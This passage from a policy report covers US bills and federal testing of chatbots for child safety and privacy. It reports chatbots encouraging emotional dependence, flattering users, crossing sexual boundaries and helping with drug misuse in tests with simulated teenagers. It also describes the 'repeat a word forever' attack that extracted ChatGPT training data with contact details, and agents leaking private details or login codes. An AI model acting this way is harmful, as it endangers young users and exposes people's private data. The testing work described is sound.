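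Even a fairly accurate age check would misclassify many adults. If a service with 10 million adult users estimates their ages from photographs and mistakes 5% of them for minors, 500,000 adults have to send further proof or lose access. The bill as introduced would have required companies to collect as little data as possible for these checks, encrypt it and delete it when they no longer need it. But the checks would still create new records linking a person's identity to an account that may contain very private conversations.

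Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates also objected to language they considered overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Broad wording is a real concern when a bill carries criminal penalties, because a cautious company may block teenagers from useful products, such as homework tutors, as well as from AI companions, to avoid any risk of prosecution.

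Senator Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the GUARD Act, compared chatbot makers with social media companies that had asked Congress to trust them, and said he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on April 30, 2026, despite what Hawley described to Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The vote made the bill available for consideration by the full Senate, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

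As introduced, the GUARD Act relied on prosecutors and courts for enforcement and gave NIST and the center no task. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue for penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. Test results could still matter, because the criminal provisions depended partly on what a company knew about its chatbot or recklessly ignored. If its own tests had shown that the chatbot encouraged one distressed teenager in 100 to self-harm, a prosecutor would have strong evidence. A company that had never run such a test could more easily plead ignorance, unless the court had an accepted standard for what the company should have checked.

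### The House bills and the FTC

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced two milder chatbot bills that are part of the House's KIDS Act package. One, the AWARE Act, would have the FTC produce educational material about chatbots for parents, teachers and young people. The material might help a parent recognize a problem, but the bill places no duty on the companies.

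As introduced, the SAFE BOTs Act would require companies to have their chatbots tell minors that they are talking to an AI system, and to stop the chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. The chatbots would also have to give minors who bring up suicide contact details for a crisis line, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce these requirements.

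Such rules are easy to check. An inspector can pose as a 14-year-old, mention suicide and see whether a crisis number appears. But a chatbot could show the number and then continue a harmful conversation, so compliance would be weak evidence of how it treats the child over the following weeks. The GUARD Act's penalties for soliciting self-harm address that problem more directly, but they are harder to apply and take effect only when something has gone badly wrong.

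Both approaches leave control of the underlying models to the developers. As introduced, neither the AWARE Act nor the SAFE BOTs Act would direct NIST to develop a test.

### A task for NIST: abuse images in training data

The PROACTIV AI Data Act would have NIST write voluntary best practices to help developers find, remove and report child sexual abuse material in their training data. Its sponsors are Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat.

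In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion links to images, used to train image generators. He found more than 3,000 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. These are a tiny share of the dataset, but each is an image of a real crime, and a model trained on such images may become better at producing new ones.

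Because possession is a crime, developers have a reason not to search their data carefully, since they may discover that they have been breaking the law. Cornyn and Kim would offer limited protection from liability to companies that follow the best practices. This is a sensible exchange if NIST sets demanding practices, but if they are lax, a company could gain legal protection for a superficial search.

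The task suits NIST well. Its 2024 report on synthetic content already covered filtering and hash matching, and a laboratory can test a screening tool by measuring how many known images it catches, without prompting a model to produce illegal material. But the bill would not require NIST to inspect any company's data, and it deals with only one kind of harm, so it would not have helped the families who testified in September 2025.

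Congress has also tried to curb abuse images through criminal law. A House bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would prohibit child pornography made with AI (Steptoe, 2026). It was still at the introduction stage in May 2026. A related bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress assigned enforcement of the removal rule to the FTC.

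### Audits and young people's data

Other proposals include the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the SAFE KIDS Act, which relies on independent audits. Such audits could be particularly valuable for privacy. An auditor with access to a company's systems can create a test account for a fictional 13-year-old, hold conversations, delete the account and then search the databases, backups and training files for traces of it.

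A company that picks its own auditor may choose one that rarely finds fault. A government body could reduce that risk by licensing auditors and specifying what they must examine. NIST's experience with measurement would be useful for this even if it never audited anyone itself.

The bills divide the work as follows. The entries for the GUARD, SAFE BOTs and AWARE acts are based on the bills as introduced.

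| Bill | Sponsors | Main purpose | Who would act | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal and others | Ban AI companions for minors; age checks; criminal penalties | US and state attorneys general, courts | Senate committee approval, April 2026 |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Houchin, Auchincloss | Disclosures, crisis information and break reminders for minors | FTC, state attorneys general | Part of the House KIDS Act package |
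| AWARE Act | Houchin, Auchincloss | Educational material on chatbots | FTC | Part of the House KIDS Act package |
| PROACTIV AI Data Act | Cornyn, Kim | Screen training data for abuse images | NIST, through voluntary guidance | Introduced in the Senate |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu, Obernolte | Broad AI package, with a legal basis for the center | The center, among others | Sent to House committees, April 2026 |
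| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Rules for large frontier developers; preemption of state laws | The center and licensed auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

### Writing the center into law

The last two bills in the table could matter more to the center than any of the chatbot bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act with Jay Obernolte on April 27, 2026. House leaders sent it to the Science Committee and six others, including those responsible for agriculture, education and taxes, according to LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The seven referrals show how broad the bill is and give many people a chance to delay it.

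If Congress set out the center's tasks in law, a commerce secretary acting alone could no longer change its mission, as Lutnick did in 2025.

Obernolte then produced a second, more ambitious draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated June 2. FedScoop reported that it would authorize $100 million a year for the center from fiscal year 2027 to 2029. That is ten times the budget the AP gave for 2026.

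Under the draft, the center would write voluntary guidance and study national security risks from AI, and the commerce secretary would appoint its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The center would also monitor foreign competitors. These tasks resemble those Lutnick gave it in 2025. According to FedScoop, the center would also evaluate AI systems, a phrase broad enough to include a chatbot for children. But if members want the center to test for harm to children or leaks of personal data, they would do better to name those subjects in the law.

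The secretary's power to appoint the director also limits the independence the draft would provide. A secretary could choose someone unlikely to publish awkward results, and the White House could still make informal requests.

The draft's new element is a system of outside auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks and reports on the risks of their models. Each would also have to hire an "independent verification organization," certified by the center, to check its compliance, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This would give the center its first role in enforcing binding rules.

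These audits would check whether a developer meets the transparency requirements, which would not necessarily help children. A company that described its cyber risks accurately could pass regardless of what its chatbot tells teenagers. The revenue threshold would also exempt smaller firms, such as a companion service with $50 million in revenue and a million teenage users, even though much larger developers with hardly any young users would need an auditor.

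In September 2025, a month before they introduced the GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a tougher approach to testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing program at the Department of Energy before releasing them. If Congress chose this option, Commerce could lose its leading role in testing frontier models, and the new program would still focus mainly on catastrophic risks.

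### Trump's order on state AI laws

While these bills were pending, Trump tried to limit state regulation of AI. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump used several indirect methods, two of which involve the Commerce Department.

President Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify "onerous" ones that conflict with federal policy. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The secretary also had to identify laws that a new Justice Department task force should consider challenging in court. Listing a law does not invalidate it, but may lead to a federal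 lawsuit against the state.

Trump also told the department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from its $42 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allows. These funds are what remains after a state has paid to build its networks. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan had asked Lutnick about them in January 2025, arguing that Congress had let states use them for purposes such as digital skills training and that the department could not take them back. Lutnick promised to ensure that states used the funds efficiently and "consistent with the law", which left open whether the department could take them back.

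The order's exemption for child safety restricts only what Trump's advisers may recommend to Congress. Trump asked them to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but told them not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on "child safety protections", data centers or governments' own use of AI. The exemption does not stop the secretary from putting a child-safety law on the list, or the task force from suing over one.

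When Trump signed the order, David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, said the administration would not oppose state measures on "kid safety". But this was a political assurance that states could not enforce in court.

The order does not define child safety either, which matters for laws such as California's on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. That law requires companies to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. Most people would call those rules child safety. But companies must also have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and report on it each year to a state office. An official who disliked the law could call the reports forced disclosure by an AI company, which is one of the things the secretary had to look for.

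The exemption does not mention privacy, so whether it covers privacy laws is even less certain. If a state banned companies from training models on teenagers' conversations, its lawyers would call the ban a child-safety protection, while a company might call it a general restriction on AI development. The order gives no way to decide which description applies.

### Should federal law override the states?

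Congress had fought over preemption before Trump signed the order. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. In the Senate, Cruz supported a version linked to broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a compromise that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt child-safety laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that almost any effective safety rule burdens the product it regulates. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

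The Great American AI Act draft revived the idea of preemption for a shorter term of three years, in exchange for federal rules on large developers. The effect on children would depend on which state laws the final text covered. If it overrode only state rules on testing and reporting by frontier developers, laws on companion chatbots would survive. A broader clause could remove those laws without replacing them, because the draft's transparency rules do not cover how chatbots treat minors.

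Supporters of preemption have some good arguments even when it comes to children. A child in a state without a chatbot law deserves the same protection as one in California. Chatbots are also hard to adapt to 50 sets of rules. If one state sets the age limit at 16 and another at 18, a company has to find out where each teenager lives as well as their age, which means collecting more data. Large developers can pay for lawyers in every state, while a small company that makes a reading tutor may give up.

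These are arguments for a federal law that protects children, but they do not justify overriding state laws before one exists. By the time Trump signed his order, California and New York had passed laws on companion chatbots, while Congress had passed none. States can also correct mistakes faster. If a rule that requires a break after three hours proves useless, one legislature can try one hour instead, and others can see whether it helps.

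Enforcement is another reason to keep the states involved. The FTC has to watch the whole economy, and its priorities can change with its leadership. Families can also turn to 50 state attorneys general. Both the GUARD Act and the SAFE BOTs Act would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but that helps families less if the same bill overrides stronger state laws.

Congress can make a federal rule a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, if federal law required chatbots to give a break reminder after three hours and a state required one after an hour, the state's rule would still apply under a floor but would be void under a ceiling. As introduced, the SAFE BOTs Act leaned toward a ceiling, because it would override state laws that cover the same matters.

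A ceiling is reasonable only if the federal rule is strong enough that states would rarely need to add to it. Given what the parents described, reminders and crisis numbers are not strong enough. A floor would cost companies more because it would preserve more differences between states, but it would also keep a weak federal bill from reducing the protection that children in California or New York already have.

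## June 2026 onward: Whether federal testers should measure harm to children and privacy

Most of the chatbot bills in Congress rely on age checks, warnings or lawsuits, none of which shows in advance how a chatbot will treat a teenager. On June 15, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group that had welcomed CAISI's creation a year earlier, called on the Commerce Department to test for this. Its report, *Growing Up With Chatbots*, by Brandie Nonnecke, Allie Maloney and Megi Llubani, asks for national "minor safety benchmarks", or standard tests of how chatbots treat users under 18.

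### What Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed

In *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*, MacKenzie writes that NIST and CAISI would begin by defining the harms and recommending ways to make models safer for minors during development and testing. CAISI would then use the benchmarks to evaluate the chatbots that American minors use most.

A chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't judge and seems to understand feelings. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that these appealing qualities also make it riskier for people who are still learning to think critically, control their emotions and form healthy relationships. Developers can adjust how human a chatbot seems, for example by having it tell jokes, imitate empathy or call itself "I". The group found that existing and proposed safeguards mostly keep children away from chatbots or give parents controls,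 and that few address how the models are designed.

This is a good argument for measuring the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), found little evidence so far that chatbots cause the harms people attribute to them. It also found a lack of independent, verifiable safety tests. A benchmark would address only the lack of tests. It can show that a chatbot encourages a simulated teenager to hide self-harm from her parents, but not how many real teenagers come to harm as a result.

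The benchmarks would be voluntary, since NIST cannot impose any. Nonnecke expects them to start "a race to the top among industry", with developers competing for good scores. That would require the center to publish the scores. Days before the group's proposal appeared, the administration had reportedly told the center to stop publishing capability reports.

The center could start with the companies it already works with. In a 2026 survey by the children's media group Common Sense Media, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a testing agreement with the center. But NIST has not announced an agreement with any company that mainly sells AI companions. By early December, NIST had listed no updates from the center that concerned minors.

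### The case for industry standards

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, published very different recommendations in August. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the policy analyst Alex Ambrose, proposes that companies write shared safety standards themselves, as makers of other consumer products do. The standards would cover emotional dependence and how a chatbot should respond when a user mentions self-harm. Ambrose also recommends better parental controls, more research, and a setting on phones and computers that signals to apps when the user is a child. She opposes bans, time limits and universal age checks.

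Ambrose worries mainly that "harm" is too vague to regulate. She asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as a sexual conversation. A company that fears lawsuits may block helpful conversations about depression or eating disorders along with the dangerous ones.

The same objection applies to a federal benchmark, although ITIF does not discuss one. Someone has to decide which answers count as failures, and companies might then adopt the government's view of a disputed subject to improve their scores. NIST could reduce this risk by starting with behavior that few people would defend, such as helping a 14-year-old misuse a drug. It could also publish a separate score for each kind of failure, so that parents can ignore any criterion they disagree with.

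ITIF's argument is weakest on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and concludes that lawmakers shouldn't ban what users enjoy. But a company that removes a harmful feature its customers like may lose them to a competitor, so voluntary industry standards are less likely to fix sycophancy than most other harms.

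Others doubt that companies will do enough unless forced. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a July report from a conservative think tank, argues that the voluntary approach has failed because companies have no incentive to let parents monitor and control their children's use of AI. ITIF also wants better parental controls but trusts companies more to provide them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risks, would require a safety evaluation before a company could offer a covered chatbot. Under the bill, meeting industry standards would not by itself prove that the company had taken proper care.

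The two think tanks' proposals are more similar than they appear, because both rely on voluntary standards. They differ mainly on who writes the standards and who checks the products. Under ITIF's plan, industry would write its own standards, and parents would have little way of knowing whether a company met them.

### Should a small office take this on?

A more practical objection is that the center has about $10 million a year and already struggles to cover hacking, biology and chemistry. Few other testers can bring in weapons experts with security clearances, but universities and charities can test a homework chatbot. If the center moved five specialists from biological weapons to companion chatbots, the country might lose work that few others could do.

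The reply is that outside testers have produced many tests but no common measure. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares six earlier evaluations involving young people, with between 299 and 1,283 test items each. Some cover children of all ages, while others mostly simulate adults, and only some grade whole conversations. A school district can't easily compare scores from different evaluations, and NIST's job is to make measurements comparable.

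Outside testers also usually have to wait until a product is on sale, while the center can test a model before release, when a developer can still fix it cheaply. Some outside testers take money from the industry. Common Sense Media's testing institute accepts funding from makers of some products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial control.

Dividing the work would answer much of the objection. NIST could write the test procedure with clinicians and let universities or charities run most of the tests. The testing program it opened in July 2026, which is separate from the center, already lets other organizations supply tasks and hidden data, so a children's hospital could in principle offer a set of conversations. The center would then need only a few people to run the same test on unreleased models. Congress would still have to pay for the work, and developers could decline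 to take part.

### Testing with simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, shows what such a test might look like. Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, some based on real cases with identifying details removed. Each scenario gives the teen's situation, an opening message and facts the teen might reveal later. A second clinician checked whether each scenario was realistic.

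A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies. At certain points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. If the chatbot suggested talking to a parent, for example, the teen agreed in one copy and refused in the other. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could see what difference the teen's reaction made.

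The test covered 18 chatbots and produced 32,555 conversations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded them against 22 criteria, marking each relevant response as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. The researchers ran the scenarios once without special instructions and once with a "teen-aware" prompt, which gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

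| Type of failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt helped every chatbot, so a developer can meaningfully improve its model's responses by telling it that the user is a teenager. But the prompt did not improve how the chatbots responded to indirect signs of suicide risk, and many improvements were only partial. On emotional dependence, for example, 67% of responses with the prompt got a partial pass and only about 18% fully met the criterion.

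Chatbots also failed more often when the teen pushed back against a refusal. Without the prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis and substance misuse rose by about 12 percentage points. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss these failures. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) similarly found that chatbots that gave good single answers could still fail in longer conversations.

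The overall figure of 43.3% makes failure look more common than it was, because the researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario. If a chatbot had a 10% chance of failing in each of nine independent versions, it would fail at least once in about 61% of scenarios (1 − 0.9^9). The versions aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. But when the researchers compared conversations in which the teen accepted or declined outside help, the failure rates were only 19.9% and 23.7%.

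Using a model as the grader makes a test of this size affordable, but someone has to check the grades. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and Claude matched the majority view in 91% of the judgments on which at least two of them agreed. Most of those judgments concerned whether a criterion applied. On the quality of the responses, the agreement score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good enough to find patterns but rather low for ranking two chatbots with similar scores. The 18 chatbots also included Claude and GPT models, so Claude was grading models from its own developer and from competitors. A federal test would do better to use several judges.

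Mock and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Replies failed 66% of the time when this reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan all the necessary steps, and 14% when it planned every step. This suggests that teaching a model to recognize danger is much less useful than teaching it what to do next.

Clinicians checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded real, but no teenagers did. Researchers face the same problem with younger children. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, had a model play a child aged 7 to 11 for five turns. Human reviewers rated 70 of 100 sampled questions as clearly childlike and 26 as having minor problems. These methods avoid exposing real children to a possibly dangerous chatbot, which is a strong reason to use them despite their flaws. However,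 20 exchanges can't show what happens after months of daily use, as in the cases parents described to the Senate.

### Testing the product

*SAFE-Teen* tested models through the interfaces that software developers use, rather than the apps that teenagers use. Those apps may estimate the user's age, filter answers and alert a parent. The test could therefore make a model look less safe than it is in the app, or miss failures in the app's protections.

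Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, tested these protections. The testers had run a full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, before OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. After the launch, they repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts to see what the new mode had changed. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

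The new mode reliably refused explicit sexual role play, but it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating produced no alert on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of such conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. Two months earlier, ITIF had cited OpenAI's age prediction as an example of good self-regulation.

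OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The headline's ratio is hard to interpret because OpenAI promises alerts only "in limited high-risk situations", so not every prompt had to trigger one. The lack of alerts from the new accounts is stronger evidence, since those testers had discussed suicidal thoughts openly.

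Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now. That recommendation depends on a judgment about how much failure to accept, which measurement alone can't settle. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* requires products to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis, and a severe harm that occurs often enough determines the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to advise parents, but a federal laboratory could publish the detection rate and leave the threshold to Congress, regulators and families.

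### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 1,000 conversations with distressed teenagers. The chance that 300 test conversations show no such failure is

0.999^300 ≈ 0.74,

so about three tests in four would make the chatbot look perfect. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of conversations *n* has to satisfy 1 − 0.999^*n* = 0.95. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000.

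In 3,000 conversations, the testers should expect about three real failures. If the model that grades the conversations wrongly marks 1% of the safe ones as failures, it adds about 30 false alarms. Clinicians would have to read all of the roughly 33 flagged transcripts to find the three real failures, which is still feasible.

Comparing two chatbots takes far more conversations. If one fails in 2 of every 1,000 conversations and the other in 1, testers would need about 23,500 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *SAFE-Teen* had roughly 900 per chatbot for each prompt. That is enough to compare chatbots on failures that happen half the time, but a ranking by their rarest failures would mostly reflect chance.

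Clinicians wrote the scenarios to be difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. A chatbot that fails in half of the scenarios may fail in a tiny share of all its conversations with teenagers. To estimate how many young people it endangers, a researcher would also need to know how often such situations come up.

### The legal obstacle to testing for abuse images

Criminal law is the obstacle to testing models for sexual images of children, because it has no general exception for safety testers. Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that federal law bans some images even if the child depicted does not exist. It bans images "indistinguishable" from a real minor engaged in sexual conduct, and it bans computer-generated images, drawings and cartoons of such conduct if they are obscene or lack serious artistic value.

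In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a later statute, section 1466A, survives because it covers only obscene material. Prosecutors have used it against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of making such images with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some images of wholly invented children may therefore be legal, but a tester can't know beforehand what a model will produce or whether the image will resemble a real child.

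These provisions concern images, so they are much less of an obstacle to testing text. *SAFE-Teen* could check whether chatbots crossed romantic or sexual boundaries with a simulated teenager. For images, testers have to rely on indirect methods.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies the problem, said red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while criminals face no such limit, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Cleaning the training data may not stop a model from producing abuse images. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing such images, but a state can't protect testers from federal prosecution.

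Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor, a law that protects responsible testers. She repeated the request in the *New York Times* after a scandal over sexualized images made with xAI's Grok. According to Newser, she compared the situation with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department decided to protect "good-faith" researchers only in 2022, after major Russian hacks. The federal center has an agreement to test xAI's models, but this cannot create an exception to criminal law.

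The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse images for the police, according to BillTrack50. It would not protect people who test AI models. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would help developers clean their training data, which is a separate task from testing models.

Britain has gone further. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. He proposed a defense for testers authorized by the government. The defense also covers tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

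The change became law on April 29, 2026, as part of the Crime and Policing Act. Testers get the defense only if a minister creates it through regulations and the government authorizes them to use it. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) adds that a minister can let organizations possess models specially adapted to produce abuse images in order to study what the models can do. Possessing such a model is otherwise a new crime, with a maximum sentence of five years.

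Authorization addresses the main objection to a safe harbor, which is that offenders would claim to be testers. The ethical problem remains, because a successful test creates a new abuse image, possibly with a real child's face. An American law could require testers to work on isolated machines, keep people from viewing images unnecessarily and delete the results quickly. Congress could name the center as an authorized tester if it wanted the center to do this work.

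### What privacy tests can detect

Privacy needs different tests. These can check whether a model repeats personal information from its training data, or whether an agent leaks information that its user gave it.

Milad Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the first kind in 2023. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to print passages from its training data, some of which included real people's contact details. With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different passages, which they confirmed by matching them to text in a huge collection of web pages. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the method of checking output against known text still works.

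The conversations of teenagers are not on the web, so an outsider can't check for them in this way. A developer can instead plant an invented record before training, such as a fictional pupil with a random six-digit code. Afterward, testers rank all million possible codes by how likely the model considers them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed this measure in 2019:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code).

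If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is about 20 bits, and the model has memorized it. If the model learned nothing about the code, the code will typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about one bit. This test requires the developer's help before training starts, but the center's agreements give it access to models that already exist.

In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Yijia Shao and colleagues tested whether AI agents leak private information. An agent might read emails that mention a pupil's therapist, then have to tell a teacher why the pupil's essay is late. A good agent would apologize for the delay without mentioning the therapist. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Meta's Llama 3 in 39%. The models did better when the researchers asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so a questionnaire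 would have underestimated the problem.

The center's 2025 tests of DeepSeek already measured how often agents gave away login codes when an attacker told them to. The center could add cases without an attacker, such as the late essay, at little extra cost. Data leaks also fit its security mission better than emotional dependence does.

### What takes an audit

These tests can't show what a company stores, sells or uses for training. If a tester fails to extract a teenager's messages from a model, the company may still have trained on them, because models don't memorize everything. Selling data to an advertiser doesn't change the model, so testing the model can't detect it.

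Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens "high risk" on responsible use of data. Its testers ask companies for information and complete their assessments whether or not they get an answer. They can identify a weak policy this way, but finding out whether the company follows its policy takes an audit. NIST could help design one, for example by working out how many deleted accounts an auditor should sample.

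Child safety and privacy can also conflict. Researchers would need real teenagers' conversations to find out how chatbots affect them over months, and those conversations are among the most private records a company holds. ITIF makes a similar point about the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would have companies keep logs of children's chats. Some teenagers ask a chatbot about their sexuality or health because they don't feel safe asking at home, and a log that their parents can read may put them at risk.

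Technical methods may eventually reduce this conflict. The center has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for analyzing data without requiring its owner to hand it over. An auditor might use such tools to count the messages from deleted accounts still on a company's servers without reading any of them.

For now, the center's access does not appear to include user data. The terms NIST has described do not mention customers' conversations, and the center can test models with prompts its own staff write. But if a developer trained a model on users' chats, testers might still extract fragments of them, perhaps more easily when the developer has removed the safeguards. The center would need rules for handling any personal information it found.
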